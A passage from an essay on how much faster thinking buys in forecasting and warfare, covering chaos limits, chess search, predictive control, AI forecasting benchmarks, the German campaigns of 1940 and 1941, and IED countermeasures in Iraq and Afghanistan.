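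The officer can improve the benchmark by adding forecasting rules to her list of options, such as "avoid the road they ambushed yesterday" or "follow the intelligence officer's advice". Hedge treats a rule just like a road, and a long list adds little regret. With a million rules, regret after 1,000 rounds is guaranteed to be at most 0.083 a round. She doesn't need to know in advance which rule to trust, but the list has to include a good one.

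## How much foresight faster thinking buys

The officer's list of rules is only as good as its forecasts, and an agent that thinks quickly might make better ones. Suppose it can do a month's reasoning in an hour, which is about 720 times human speed if every hour of the month counts. The extra thought helps it see further ahead if the hard part is working out the consequences of known facts, but helps much less if the facts are missing.

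### Serial and parallel thinking

An agent could do a month's reasoning in an hour by thinking 720 times faster, or by running 720 copies of itself at ordinary speed. Copies can divide up a task like reading 720 reports, but they help little with long chains of reasoning, such as working out a reply to the enemy's reply to an attack, because each step needs the answer to the previous one. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, draws the same distinction when it compares Bostrom's "speed superintelligence" to a processor with a faster clock and his "collective superintelligence" to many processors working in parallel. Serial speed is more flexible, because one fast agent can also do the copies' work, one task after another.

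In either case the agent gets only an hour's worth of new observations. Its forecast will be more up to date than a human analyst's, but the agent can't observe in an hour how a month of fighting turns out.

### How far ahead chaos lets anyone see

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays better than a simple baseline, such as the average weather for the time of year. In a chaotic system, small errors in the initial measurements grow by a roughly constant factor in each period. If they double every d days, then

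forecast horizon = d × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days, and the initial error is 1% of the largest tolerable one.

| Measurements | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| As they are | 13 days |
| 10 times more precise | 20 days |
| 1,000 times more precise | 33 days |
| 1,000,000 times more precise | 53 days |

A thousandfold improvement in measurement precision is about ten doublings, so it extends the forecast by about 20 days. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. To see a year further ahead, the forecaster would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

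Even this may be too optimistic for the weather, because small disturbances in the atmosphere tend to grow faster than large ones. If each tenfold improvement in precision extended the forecast by half as many days as the one before, no amount of precision could extend it by more than twice what the first improvement did.

Thinking can't replace missing precision. Suppose a system's state is a decimal number, such as 0.314159…, that loses its first digit every day while the others move one place to the left. Tomorrow it will be 0.14159…. Someone who has measured six digits still knows the first digit after five days, but after six days knows nothing, because the state then depends entirely on digits that nobody measured. The rule is known perfectly and is easy to apply, so an agent that thinks 720 times faster would finish the same forecast sooner but couldn't extend it.

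Most real forecasters are probably not this close to the limits of their data. With more thought, they can fix a bad model, learn more from old observations, or work out what to measure next. They lack some facts only because nobody has had time to look them up. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. In such cases, faster research improves foresight until the agent has read everything relevant.

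### Search time in chess

Chess players can see the whole position and know all the rules, so only the amount of thinking they do limits their forecasts. But the number of possible lines of play multiplies with every move, so look-ahead grows only with the logarithm of thinking time. If a program had to examine 30 legal moves in every position, searching 720 times as many positions would take it less than two moves deeper, counting each side's moves separately. If it discarded enough bad lines that each further move only doubled the work, the same increase would take it nine or ten moves deeper.

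Deeper search is useful only if it wins more games. *Time odds matches* measured this by having each of two chess programs play against a copy of itself that had a different amount of time. The table shows the gain from each doubling of time in Elo points, the standard rating scale, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%.

| Increase in thinking time | Stockfish 14 | Komodo Dragon 2.5 |
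|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 seconds | +37 | +55 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | +35 | +47 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | +15 | +44 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | +27 | +34 |

Given sixteen times as long to think as its opponent, Stockfish should score about 66% against a copy of itself, and Komodo about 74%. Komodo gains less from each successive doubling of thinking time, while Stockfish's gains are less regular. In the TalkChess forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass writes that a doubling of speed used to be worth about 70 Elo points and is now worth almost nothing to the top engines. He gives no measurements, and the matches above suggest that "almost nothing" is too low, at least for engines of that generation at short time limits.

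Chess is an imperfect guide to other contests. Strong engines draw many of their games, so extra thinking has little room to improve their results, and Blass suspects that they would gain more from it in a version of chess without draws. Wars and markets don't have that limit, but the value of a deeper search there, as with a simulation, depends on how accurate its model is.

### What another step of prediction is worth

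In many contests, unlike in chess after a piece is lost, a planner can correct its course as it goes. Control theorists have calculated how much a forecast helps in that case. In a simple example, a pilot tries to keep a boat on a line. At each step a gust moves the boat and the pilot pushes back. Her penalty is the square of her distance from the line plus the square of her push.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *The Power of Predictions in Online Control*, study problems like this in which the pilot knows the next k gusts exactly. They prove that the value of knowing one more gust shrinks exponentially as k grows. For random, independent gusts with a variance of 1, their formula gives these costs:

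| Gusts known in advance | Average cost per step |
|---|---|
| None | 1.618 |
| 1 | 0.618 |
| 2 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.451 |
| All of them | 0.447 |

Foreseeing each further gust is worth about a seventh as much as foreseeing the one before it. The pilot's corrections remove about 62% of any deviation at every step, so she can wait until a distant gust is closer before responding to it.

If pushing is penalized a hundred times as heavily, the planner removes only about 10% of a deviation at each step, and foreseeing each further gust is worth 82% as much as foreseeing the one before. The value drops below 1% of the first gust's only at the 25th gust, compared with the fourth under the lighter penalty. Looking further ahead is therefore more useful when changing course is harder. Acting more often shortens the look-ahead a planner needs, but only up to a point, because the penalty on pushing still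 limits how quickly it can correct.

Yu and colleagues also show that a simple method does nearly as well as possible. The pilot plans the best moves for the steps she can foresee, makes the first move, and then plans again. They judge the method by its dynamic regret, which is how much more loss it incurs than a planner who knew the entire future. This is a much harder standard than the best single road in the supply officer's problem. Even so, the look-ahead needed to keep total dynamic regret below a fixed limit grows only with the logarithm of the length of the task. The same rates hold if an adversary chooses the gusts to do as much harm as possible, but the pilot must still see the adversary's next k choices in advance, and few generals can count on having that information.

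*Online Optimal Control with Linear Dynamics and Predictions* (Li, Chen and Li, 2019) gets a similar result for a planner that knows its upcoming costs. Dynamic regret again shrinks exponentially with the look-ahead, but more slowly in systems that respond sluggishly, so a long lead time reduces the benefit of foresight as well as of speed. If an action takes p steps to work through the system, a look-ahead of W steps allows only about (W − 1)/p rounds of improvement to the plan. With W = 13, that means twelve rounds if p is 1 and only two if p is 6.

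Both papers assume that the system responds linearly to pushes, that the planner knows how it responds, and that the planner's predictions are exact within the window. Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information*, allow forecasts that get worse with distance, in an environment whose rules change over time. They find that the harm from a forecast error shrinks exponentially with how far ahead the error lies. In one simulation, a program assigned jobs to three servers and planned ten steps ahead. When the variance of its forecast errors grew to 40 times its initial level by the end of the window, its regret only doubled.

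Zhang and colleagues' proof requires the effect of any mistake to fade with time, so it doesn't cover an opponent who changes strategy permanently after a single trigger, or the loss of an army. If one early move settles everything that follows, a forecast of the distant future can be worth as much as a forecast of tomorrow. Their conclusion that distant forecast errors matter little also depends on those errors growing more slowly than exponentially. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially until they are near their maximum size, so planning further ahead could make the decision worse.

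### Barak, Edelman and Kosoy on long horizons

Barak and Edelman argue more broadly that the returns to cognitive skill diminish as the horizon lengthens. A sophisticated forecaster easily beats a rule of thumb at short range, but uncertainty grows with the horizon until even the best forecaster can do no better. They therefore expect AI to have a large advantage as an engineer but a much smaller one, if any, as a chief executive, especially against people who have their own AI tools.

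As evidence, they cite weather forecasts, which have improved greatly with technology but still become sharply less accurate as the number of days ahead increases. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or hopeless and work on those in a "Goldilocks zone" where effort helps. Both examples support the claim that a forecast horizon exists, but neither shows where it lies for wars or companies.

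Barak and Edelman also cite the Swedish army's tests of cognitive ability. Men who became doctors scored on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 0.85 for chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees and about 0.6 for mayors. Yet the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, at around 3 standard deviations above the mean.

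This evidence is weak because it compares people in different jobs rather than good leaders with bad ones, and medical schools may select harder on test scores than boards do. Among chief executives, scores rise with firm size, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest. One would expect the opposite if cognitive skill mattered less for larger, longer-term decisions, though big firms may just be able to pay more for talent.

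AI might have trouble learning long-range strategy because long attempts rarely succeed. If every step carries a 5% risk of a dead end, about 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. A system that learns only from final results would then have very few successes to learn from. AlphaZero could return to an earlier chess position and try a different move, but nobody can do that in a real campaign.

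A commenter on the essay objects that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. They don't have to show quite that much, because the AI would also have to recognise in advance that the plan would work.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, raised a more fundamental objection. She argued that chaos erases information about the starting point only in systems that stay within bounds and settle into a stable statistical pattern, as the weather roughly does. Wealth and technology have kept growing and are far from their physical limits. An AI could therefore still have a large advantage in long-term planning.

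Barak answered that the future has a predictable part, such as a growth trend, and a chaotic part. A fairly simple baseline captures the predictable part about as well as anything can. The chaotic part is noise in the long run, and complicated rules are more sensitive to noise than simple ones. Kosoy wanted a more rigorous version of this argument, and replied that fast and slow processes run at the same time, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do now.

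Kosoy seems right that unpredictable details don't rule out useful long-range plans. Suppose two rivals start with equal resources and grow at 5% and 7% a year. After 20 years the faster-growing one has about 46% more, without having had to predict any particular event. Barak could reply that both rivals can follow a rule as simple as "invest in growth", but simple rules can be very hard to find. Barak and Edelman themselves point out that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover and that undergraduates now learn it. A better thinker might therefore gain a lasting lead by finding such a rule first, unless others could copy it quickly.

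### Steering without predicting

Many people can keep a broomstick balanced on a palm for a minute, even though nobody can predict which way it will be leaning at the end. They do it by watching which way it starts to fall and moving their hand.

Suppose a system's deviation from the state an agent wants doubles every day, and the agent can measure that deviation to within 0.01. Each correction then leaves an error of up to 0.01, which grows until the next correction. The error can reach 0.02 with daily corrections, 0.32 with corrections every five days, and about 10 with corrections every ten days, which is 512 times the daily figure. Delay mattered much less with the drifting target, because there the squared error grew only in proportion to the age of the information. Speed is therefore especially valuable in unstable situations, where long forecasts are worth least.

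The agent still needs a short forecast to know which way a push will move the system, and it must be able to push hard enough. Meteorologists understand storms well but can't steer them, and an opponent may push back. Lead time also matters here, because if a correction takes ten days to work, the agent's error of 0.01 will have grown to about 10 by then, however often it acts.

An agent can also steer well without knowing where it should go. Someone with quick hands, for example, can keep a broomstick upright without knowing whether upright will be a good position for it in a year.

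### AI forecasters and the best humans in late 2026

AI systems have recently become much better at forecasting. The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. It compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy.

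Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports early ForecastBench scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and about 0.121 for the general public. The best models scored about 0.122 when they saw the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they didn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 projection that AI would match superforecasters around late 2026.

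In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

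In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim of parity. It points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the Institute has to rely on statistical adjustments to compare them with newer AI forecasts. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. The Institute also claims only that the best models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and a test with too few questions could miss a real difference.

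In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked whether ForecastBench entrants could beat the market prices they were given. As of 11 August, none of the 527 entrants, including the superforecasters' median forecast, had clearly done so after a correction for the number of tests. On those questions, parity between humans and AIs may mean little more than that both do about as well as someone who copies the price.

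Almost all of this evidence concerns short horizons. The Metaculus Cup's questions had to resolve by September. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published before the July announcement, noted that only a fraction of ForecastBench questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Nobody can yet say whether AI matches the best humans at forecasting several years ahead. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blogger asked a commercial AI forecaster whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After five minutes it put the probability at 7%, but the outcome won't be known until 2040.

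Skill seems to extend the forecasting horizon over months. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study, led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, that found superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large gain from a difference in skill between humans, so even if Barak and Edelman are right about diminishing returns, more skill still helped at 300 days.

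AI forecasters may not improve much beyond the best humans if the remaining uncertainty cannot be reduced. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. The post argues in response that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable, and that even these small percentages represent a sizeable gain in knowledge. It puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will forecast far better than top humans.

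A strategist also needs to forecast what will happen if it takes one action and not another, which these tests mostly don't measure. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions and expected gradual improvement, but they were still working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

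## The German campaigns of 1940 and 1941

In early 1940 the German general staff had to predict where the Allied armies would be, and how soon they would respond, if German tanks came through the Ardennes, the wooded hills of Luxembourg and southern Belgium. Germany forecast this well and defeated France in six weeks. In June 1941 it invaded the Soviet Union with much worse forecasts, and after months of fast advances it failed to win. The two campaigns are a rough test of what speed can achieve with and without a sound forecast.

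### What each side expected

The Allies expected a long war. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) describes their plan to stay on the defensive for about two years while France and Britain built up their forces. General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, assumed the main German attack would come through central Belgium. He planned to meet it there, which would keep the fighting away from France's northern industry and add Belgian divisions to his own.

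Gamelin's plan became riskier with each revision. In September 1939 he meant to advance only to the river Escaut and keep much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims. In November he moved the line 65 to 95 km further east, to the river Dyle, and assigned the whole Seventh Army to the advance. In March 1940 he decided to send that army on to Breda in the Netherlands. He had now committed his best mobile troops on the basis of a single forecast of the German attack, along with the reserve he would need if that forecast was wrong.

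The French army had an accurate forecast of how quickly the Germans could reach the river Meuse. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat ran an exercise in which the Germans attacked through the Ardennes, and the French side collapsed. He concluded that a real attack could reach the Meuse in 60 hours. The official view remained that it would take two weeks, but in 1940 the Germans took 57 hours. As late as 7 May, General Charles Huntziger, whose Second Army held the town of Sedan on the Meuse, ruled out an attack there, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*.

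The Germans had originally planned the attack through Belgium that Gamelin expected. Shuster writes that Hitler found it too predictable and adopted General Erich von Manstein's idea of striking the weak French centre. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, opposed this at first. The staff then tested it in war games, which were one of the German army's main ways of training commanders (Vego, 2012, *German War Gaming*). At a game in Koblenz in February, Heinz Guderian, who would lead the attack at Sedan, proposed crossing the Meuse on the fifth day. Halder thought a proper attack would not be possible until the ninth or tenth day.

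Ernest May (2000), in *Strange Victory*, gives German intelligence much of the credit for the German victory. In war games, the intelligence officer Ulrich Liss played the Allied commander and had the Allied armies march into Belgium and respond slowly to the attack further south. In a note on May's book, Bernstein contrasts this use of intelligence with that of the Allies, who collected a great deal of raw information that their commanders ignored. The University of Sydney's *Ernest May, ‘Strange Victory’* says May considers the Allies' misreading of German intentions their major error.

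### From the Ardennes to the Channel

| Date in May 1940 | German forces | Allied forces |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Invade the Low Countries and enter the Ardennes | March into Belgium and the Netherlands |
| 12 | Take Sedan; some troops cross the Meuse further north, at Houx | Give up Sedan without resistance |
| 13 | Infantry cross at Sedan after eight hours of bombing | Many defenders flee after a false report of tanks |
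| 14 | Tanks cross; Guderian turns west | Counter-attack fails; bombers fail to stop the crossing |
| 15 | Break out of the Houx bridgehead | An armoured division has to stop for fuel |
| 16 | Reach the outskirts of Saint-Quentin | Send in a new armoured division |
| 20 | Reach the Channel | Northern armies lose their land link with the rest of France |
| 21 | Hold off an attack at Arras | Attack at Arras with 88 British tanks |
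| 24 | Halt short of Dunkirk on Hitler's orders | Fall back towards the coast |

At Sedan, Guderian had 141 guns to the French 174, and little ammunition, because traffic jams in the Ardennes stretched for some 250 km. He relied on aircraft instead. The bombing destroyed no bunkers with direct hits and caused only 56 French casualties, but it cut the telephone cables, most of which the French had laid in the open. At about 7 p.m. on 13 May, a garbled report from an artillery observer started a rumour that German tanks were near the village of Bulson. Most of the French gunners and infantry abandoned their heavy equipment, although the first German tank did not cross the Meuse until about twelve hours later.

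At about the same time, General Lafontaine, whose division held the sector, received two infantry regiments and two tank battalions for a counter-attack. Weapons and Warfare reports that he took nine hours to issue the order. He had a plan but wanted permission from his corps commander, and he spent part of the night driving in search of him. His tanks needed 75 minutes to cover the last 2 km to the ridge at Bulson, where German tanks had arrived a few minutes before them. Lafontaine ordered a retreat at 10.45 a.m., when the other half of his force was only just reaching its starting line.

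Something similar happened further north. Troops from Erwin Rommel's division crossed the Meuse at Houx before midnight on 12 May. According to Weapons and Warfare, the French 1st Armoured Division didn't receive orders to move against this sector until early on 14 May. It set off at 1 p.m. and made slow progress on roads full of refugees. By 15 May, the order, which had been reasonable on 13 May, was useless. The division's commander had put the fuel trucks at the back of the column, so Rommel's tanks came upon two of its battalions while they were refuelling that day.

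German orders also arrived late. General Ewald von Kleist, Guderian's superior, wanted the air force to hit Sedan in one massed strike, whereas Guderian had arranged a day of continuous smaller raids. The air commander followed Guderian's plan and later said the official order had reached him too late. But German subordinates trained in mission command usually kept moving when orders were late or missing. One party of eleven men knocked out seven bunkers on its own initiative and opened the way for a division.

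On 14 May the high command wanted the tanks to wait for the infantry. Guderian's first tanks had crossed the river only that morning, but he sent two of his three divisions west and left the third, with one infantry regiment, to hold the bridgehead. The French attacked the bridgehead through the village of Stonne, which changed hands 17 times by 17 May. That day Guderian's superiors stopped him because they feared an attack on his long southern flank, but they soon let him continue under the label "reconnaissance in force".

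Bernstein says the French took four days to realise they had been fooled. On 16 May they sent in Colonel Charles de Gaulle's 4th Armoured Division. The French government history site Chemins de mémoire says they had created it only six days earlier. *Defeat and Division* (2022), a history of France at war, calls de Gaulle's three counter-attacks improvised and totally ineffective.

The tanks reached the Channel on 20 May. Four days later, Hitler confirmed an order by the army group's commander to stop them short of Dunkirk, and he kept them there until 26 May. Historians have variously blamed worn-out tanks, fear of another attack like the one at Arras, and Hitler's wish to assert his authority over the army staff. The halt gave the slower side two days to organise the defence of the port from which most of the trapped troops escaped.

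### Tempo, foresight and luck

Speed mattered most on the night of 13 May. A French attack that night would have met tired German infantry with no tanks across the river. Even if it had failed, it might have kept the Germans off the ridge until stronger French forces arrived. A French command that made the same mistaken forecast but decided faster might have saved the position.

A better forecast might also have saved the French at Sedan. The division there consisted mainly of reservists, most of them over 30, who had spent more time building fortifications than training. The French army gave it 422 mines. If Gamelin had believed Prételat, he could have put good troops there months earlier, and they would have depended much less on quick orders. The French had neither speed nor foresight at Sedan, though they could have managed with either.

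The lack of a reserve made both faults worse. Gamelin's plan of September 1939 would have kept the Seventh Army at Reims, about 80 km from the breakthrough at Sedan, where even a slow headquarters might have got it into position in time. Instead it was on its way to Breda. A large reserve protects well against bad forecasts because it can wait until the enemy's plan is clear.

As attackers, the Germans seem to have needed both speed and foresight. Fast tanks could not have drawn the best Allied armies away from the main attack. HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* calls the Allied advance a pair of brilliant manoeuvres "for the wrong side". If those armies had stayed on the French border, the same crossing would have broken the French line but trapped far fewer troops behind it. But carrying out the right plan at Halder's pace would have given the French at least five more days at Sedan,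 where they were due to finish moving in a second division on 13 or 14 May.

The Germans succeeded partly through luck. CBS News reports that Rommel's men crossed at Houx by a weir and a lock that the French had left intact because two units sharing the sector couldn't agree on which of them should blow up the crossing. At Sedan, French artillery destroyed 81 of one German division's 96 rubber boats, but the division still got across thanks to a party of eleven. With so many accidents in three days, it's hard to say how often the same plan would have worked.

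### The blitzkrieg debate

Boyd used the 1940 campaign in the West as a model of fighting at high tempo. Most specialists now doubt that Germany had a doctrine called blitzkrieg, or "lightning war", though people often describe the campaign as its first full use. The German army historian Karl-Heinz Frieser did most to change specialists' minds. In the subtitle of his chapter *The war in the West, 1939–1940* (Frieser, 2015), he calls the campaign "an unplanned Blitzkrieg", and he told CBS News that the high command had been planning for a repeat of the long struggle of the First World War.

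German arms production supports his view. Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, points out that in December 1939 Hitler's priority was to triple ammunition output within six months, which would have suited a slow war of attrition better than a rapid tank advance. Johann von Kielmansegg, the supply officer of one of Guderian's divisions, recalled "ad hoc improvisation". His division had orders to reach the Meuse in three days, and its staff worked out how to do it. These methods were turned into a system only afterwards.

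American military writers have largely accepted this. The Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* calls the idea that Germany deliberately designed blitzkrieg a "bogus belief", and Richardson, in *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, finds no major breakthrough in the art of running campaigns. Robert Citino (2005), in *The German Way of War*, traces this way of fighting back to Prussia, a fairly poor state that had stronger neighbours and needed to win its wars quickly. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design* is more critical of Frieser and argues for keeping the word, which can fairly describe how the Germans fought even if no manual prescribed it.

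Frieser and Shuster disagree about where the Allies went wrong. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's summary of Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, both sides had sound plans, and the outcome depended on how each side carried its plan out amid friction and uncertainty. Shuster thinks Gamelin's plan had lost the campaign before it began. Frieser's account better explains why the French lost at Sedan, where they had several chances to recover, while Shuster's better explains why a defeat in one sector led to the loss of the Allies' best armies.

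If Frieser is right, 1940 is good evidence for adapting as you go. The Germans predicted the Allies' first move well but their own campaign much less well. Halder expected a slower crossing, and few of Guderian's superiors foresaw how quickly he would reach the sea. After this victory, German generals risked concluding that they could win the same way anywhere.

### The same tempo in the Soviet Union

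In *Rejecting Catastrophe*, Megargee describes that kind of overconfidence, together with racist contempt for the Soviet population. The generals planned to destroy the Red Army west of the Dnieper and Dvina rivers and expected the Soviet government to collapse soon afterwards. They allowed eleven to fourteen weeks for the campaign, including a three-week pause for supplies. According to planning records held by the Nuremberg Trials Project, 130 to 140 divisions would be enough, and the campaign had to prevent the "regeneration" of the Russian army. German intelligence estimated the Red Army at 2 million men when it had more than 5 million.

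The invasion began on 22 June 1941, and by 1 July the Germans had killed or captured more than 400,000 Soviet soldiers in the central sector alone. Two days later, Halder wrote in his diary that they had probably won the campaign within fourteen days. They captured over 600,000 men around Kiev in September. In October they broke through in front of Moscow, opening a 480 km gap in the Soviet line. The Soviets lost another million men there, including more than 685,000 prisoners.

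The Soviet Union replaced these armies faster than Germany could destroy them. It called up 5.3 million more men by 1 July. By 1 August it had formed 144 new divisions and lost 46, or about 25 formed and eight lost each week. On 11 August Halder wrote that Germany had expected about 200 enemy divisions and already counted 360. He complained that if the Germans smashed a dozen, the Russians put up another dozen.

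Megargee warns that Halder edited his diary heavily after the war, so the entry may make him seem more clear-sighted than he was. Halder also noted that the new divisions were poorly armed and often badly led. But they didn't have to match German divisions to keep the war going into the winter.

Supply got harder with every advance. Soviet railways used a different gauge, so German trains couldn't run on them until engineers had converted the track, and trucks had to cover the distance beyond the last usable station. Suppose a truck travels 200 km a day. It can deliver a load every day to troops 100 km beyond the station, but only every five days to troops 500 km beyond it. The army also lost 25 to 30% of its working transport vehicles in the first month. Together, the longer trips in this example and the loss of vehicles would cut deliveries to about a seventh of their original level.

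By November the average German infantry division was at 65% of its strength and the average armoured division at 35%. Total losses were close to 700,000 men. Winter clothing was still in depots in Poland, because the army had used its limited transport for fuel and ammunition. The army would have had to decide months ahead to bring the clothing forward, but the generals had expected to win before they needed much of it.

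The army's speed also depended on decisions at the top, which were slow. Guderian later wrote that his orders took him only as far as the area around Smolensk, where he was to receive new ones. Halder wanted to go on to Moscow, while Hitler preferred Leningrad and Ukraine. They had left this disagreement unresolved for months, and the turn towards Kiev began only on 25 August. A short-term plan can work well if commanders settle the next step quickly, but Halder and Hitler had not agreed on how the war would end, so they had no agreed way to choose that step.

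In December it was the Germans who were surprised and slow to react. The Soviets secretly gathered a force with twice as many men as the Germans at the points of attack, while German intelligence believed the Soviets were too exhausted to attack. The German high command took several days to understand how serious the counter-offensive was. On 8 December the army's commander, Walther von Brauchitsch, told the troops to organise their defence after finishing the operation against Moscow. Megargee remarks that these orders were out of date before Brauchitsch issued them, much like Lafontaine's at Sedan.

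### Could an earlier drive on Moscow have won?

Many German generals blamed the campaign's failure on Hitler's turn towards Kiev. Fedor von Bock, who commanded the central army group, complained in his diary that the mass of the Soviet army was in front of him, on the road to Moscow, and that the turn south was a sideshow (quoted in Weapons and Warfare). In *Hitler's Panzers East*, R. H. S. Stolfi (1991) agrees that Germany could have won by going for Moscow in August.

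Other historians think the army was no longer able to advance on Moscow. Martin van Creveld (1977), in *Supplying War*, concludes that at the end of August 1941 its supply system could have supported only part of Bock's forces on the way there. David Stahel (2009), in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East*, argues that the tank divisions were already so worn down that the plan for a quick victory had failed by then. An army heading for Moscow would also have left the Soviet troops around Kiev on its southern flank.

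The generals had an interest in blaming Hitler, and they influenced how the story was told. The US Army's history of German planning, Blau (1955), drew on studies by former German generals, including Halder. Those who doubt that an earlier drive on Moscow would have won the war seem to have the stronger case. Losing Moscow, a major rail and political centre, would have hurt the Soviet Union badly, but Germany would have won only if the Soviet government had then collapsed, and the forecast that it would collapse had already proved wrong in July.

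This is easier to see in hindsight. The CIA's *Eastern Front Turning Point*, a history of an early American estimate of German supply problems, notes that in December 1941 it was still unclear whether Germany could finish off the Soviet Union in the spring. But German planners could have known more than they did, since the width of Soviet railway track and the muddy season each autumn were not secret.

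### Depth, recovery and supply

| | France, 1940 | Soviet Union, 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the starting line | About 330 km to the Channel | 1,000 to 1,500 km to the objectives |
| Time | 10 days to the Channel | 11 to 14 weeks planned; unfinished after five months |
| Enemy's recovery | Four days to recognise the main attack, with the mobile reserve already in the north | 144 new divisions in the first 40 days |
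| Supply | Trucks on good roads, over a short distance | Poor roads, railways to convert and a winter to prepare for |

In 1940 the decisive operation was over before most remedies could take effect. If Gamelin had ordered a new army on 14 May, it would not have been trained and equipped by 20 May. In 1941 the Germans needed to win several such operations in a row, and each gave the Soviets weeks to call up more men. They could do this only because they had trained reservists in peacetime. Soviet commanders fought clumsily that summer, but the country's earlier preparations gave them time to learn.

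The contrast between the two campaigns refutes the claim that the faster side always wins. It doesn't show how much speed helps on average, since the campaigns also differed in climate, politics and the size of the enemy's population. The 1941 campaign doesn't separate the effects of speed and foresight any better than the 1940 campaign does, because Germany's forecasts were so bad that it might have lost at any speed. A slower German army would probably have done worse in 1941, because it would have trapped fewer Soviet troops that summer.

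The Germans also failed to foresee the effects of their conduct. Some people in the Soviet Union at first welcomed them as liberators from Stalin. Following their orders and plans, the Germans then murdered Jews, Communists and many others, starved prisoners and took food from civilians. Advancing faster only brought more people under this treatment sooner. Megargee argues that because the Germans expected an easy victory, they saw no reason to make concessions to the population. The Soviets correctly concluded that they were fighting for their existence, which made the political collapse on which the German plan depended unlikely.

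## Insurgents and armies in Iraq and Afghanistan

In 1941 the faster army lost to an enemy that could replace its losses. In Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001, the United States and its allies were much richer than the insurgents but, at first, slower to adapt. Small groups of insurgents changed their methods within weeks, while American countermeasures often took months or years to arrive. Later, American special operations forces also became very fast.

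### Bombs, jammers and armour

The insurgents' main weapon was the improvised explosive device, or IED, usually a bomb hidden in or beside a road. In *How the IED Won* (Shell, 2017), a US Navy bomb disposal officer attributes more than 3,500 American deaths to IEDs, about 60% of the total in Iraq and half of the total in Afghanistan.

Each side kept responding to the other's last change. The exchanges in the table come from The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*, StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2005), the reporter Rick Atkinson's *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (2007), and *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018).

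| Coalition measure | What it took | Insurgents' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A better jammer to block radio triggers, late 2002 | About a year from the invasion of Afghanistan | Soon switched to other frequencies |
| Jammers covering more frequencies, by early 2005 | Days or weeks to design an update, months to approve it | Found the frequencies that the jammers still missed |
| Heavier armour in Iraq, by 2005 | Billions of dollars, together with other defences | Large bombs under the road, which rose in western Iraq from a few a month to four a day within a year |
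| Rollers pushed ahead of vehicles, 2006 | Little money | By 2007, bombs that hit the vehicle behind the roller |
| Jammers against common radio triggers in Afghanistan | $2.3 billion | Another trigger at about the same price as the old one |
| Large numbers of metal detectors | Radar as well, from 2010 | Bombs that the detectors missed |

Suppose bombers need two weeks to find a gap in a new jammer, and the army needs 26 weeks to close it. The jammer is then fully effective for only two weeks in every 28, or 7% of the time. If the army cut its delay to four weeks, the share would rise to a third, even if the bombers still needed only two. These figures understate the value of jammers, because an old one still blocks the old triggers. The gaps were hard to track. In early 2006, according to Small Wars Journal, an army intelligence officer in Baghdad and a navy engineer were matching the insurgents'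 frequencies against 14 kinds of jammer on one vast spreadsheet.

Vehicles took longer. American field commanders formally requested mine-resistant trucks in early 2005, but the Pentagon didn't invite bids until November 2006. Trebbi and colleagues report that the United States then allocated $50 billion to building and deploying the trucks. Some laboratory projects never reached soldiers. In one, according to Atkinson, the Pentagon spent more than $2 million training honeybees to stick out their tongues when they smelled explosives, and the general in charge of the anti-bomb task force questioned how a platoon would manage the bees.

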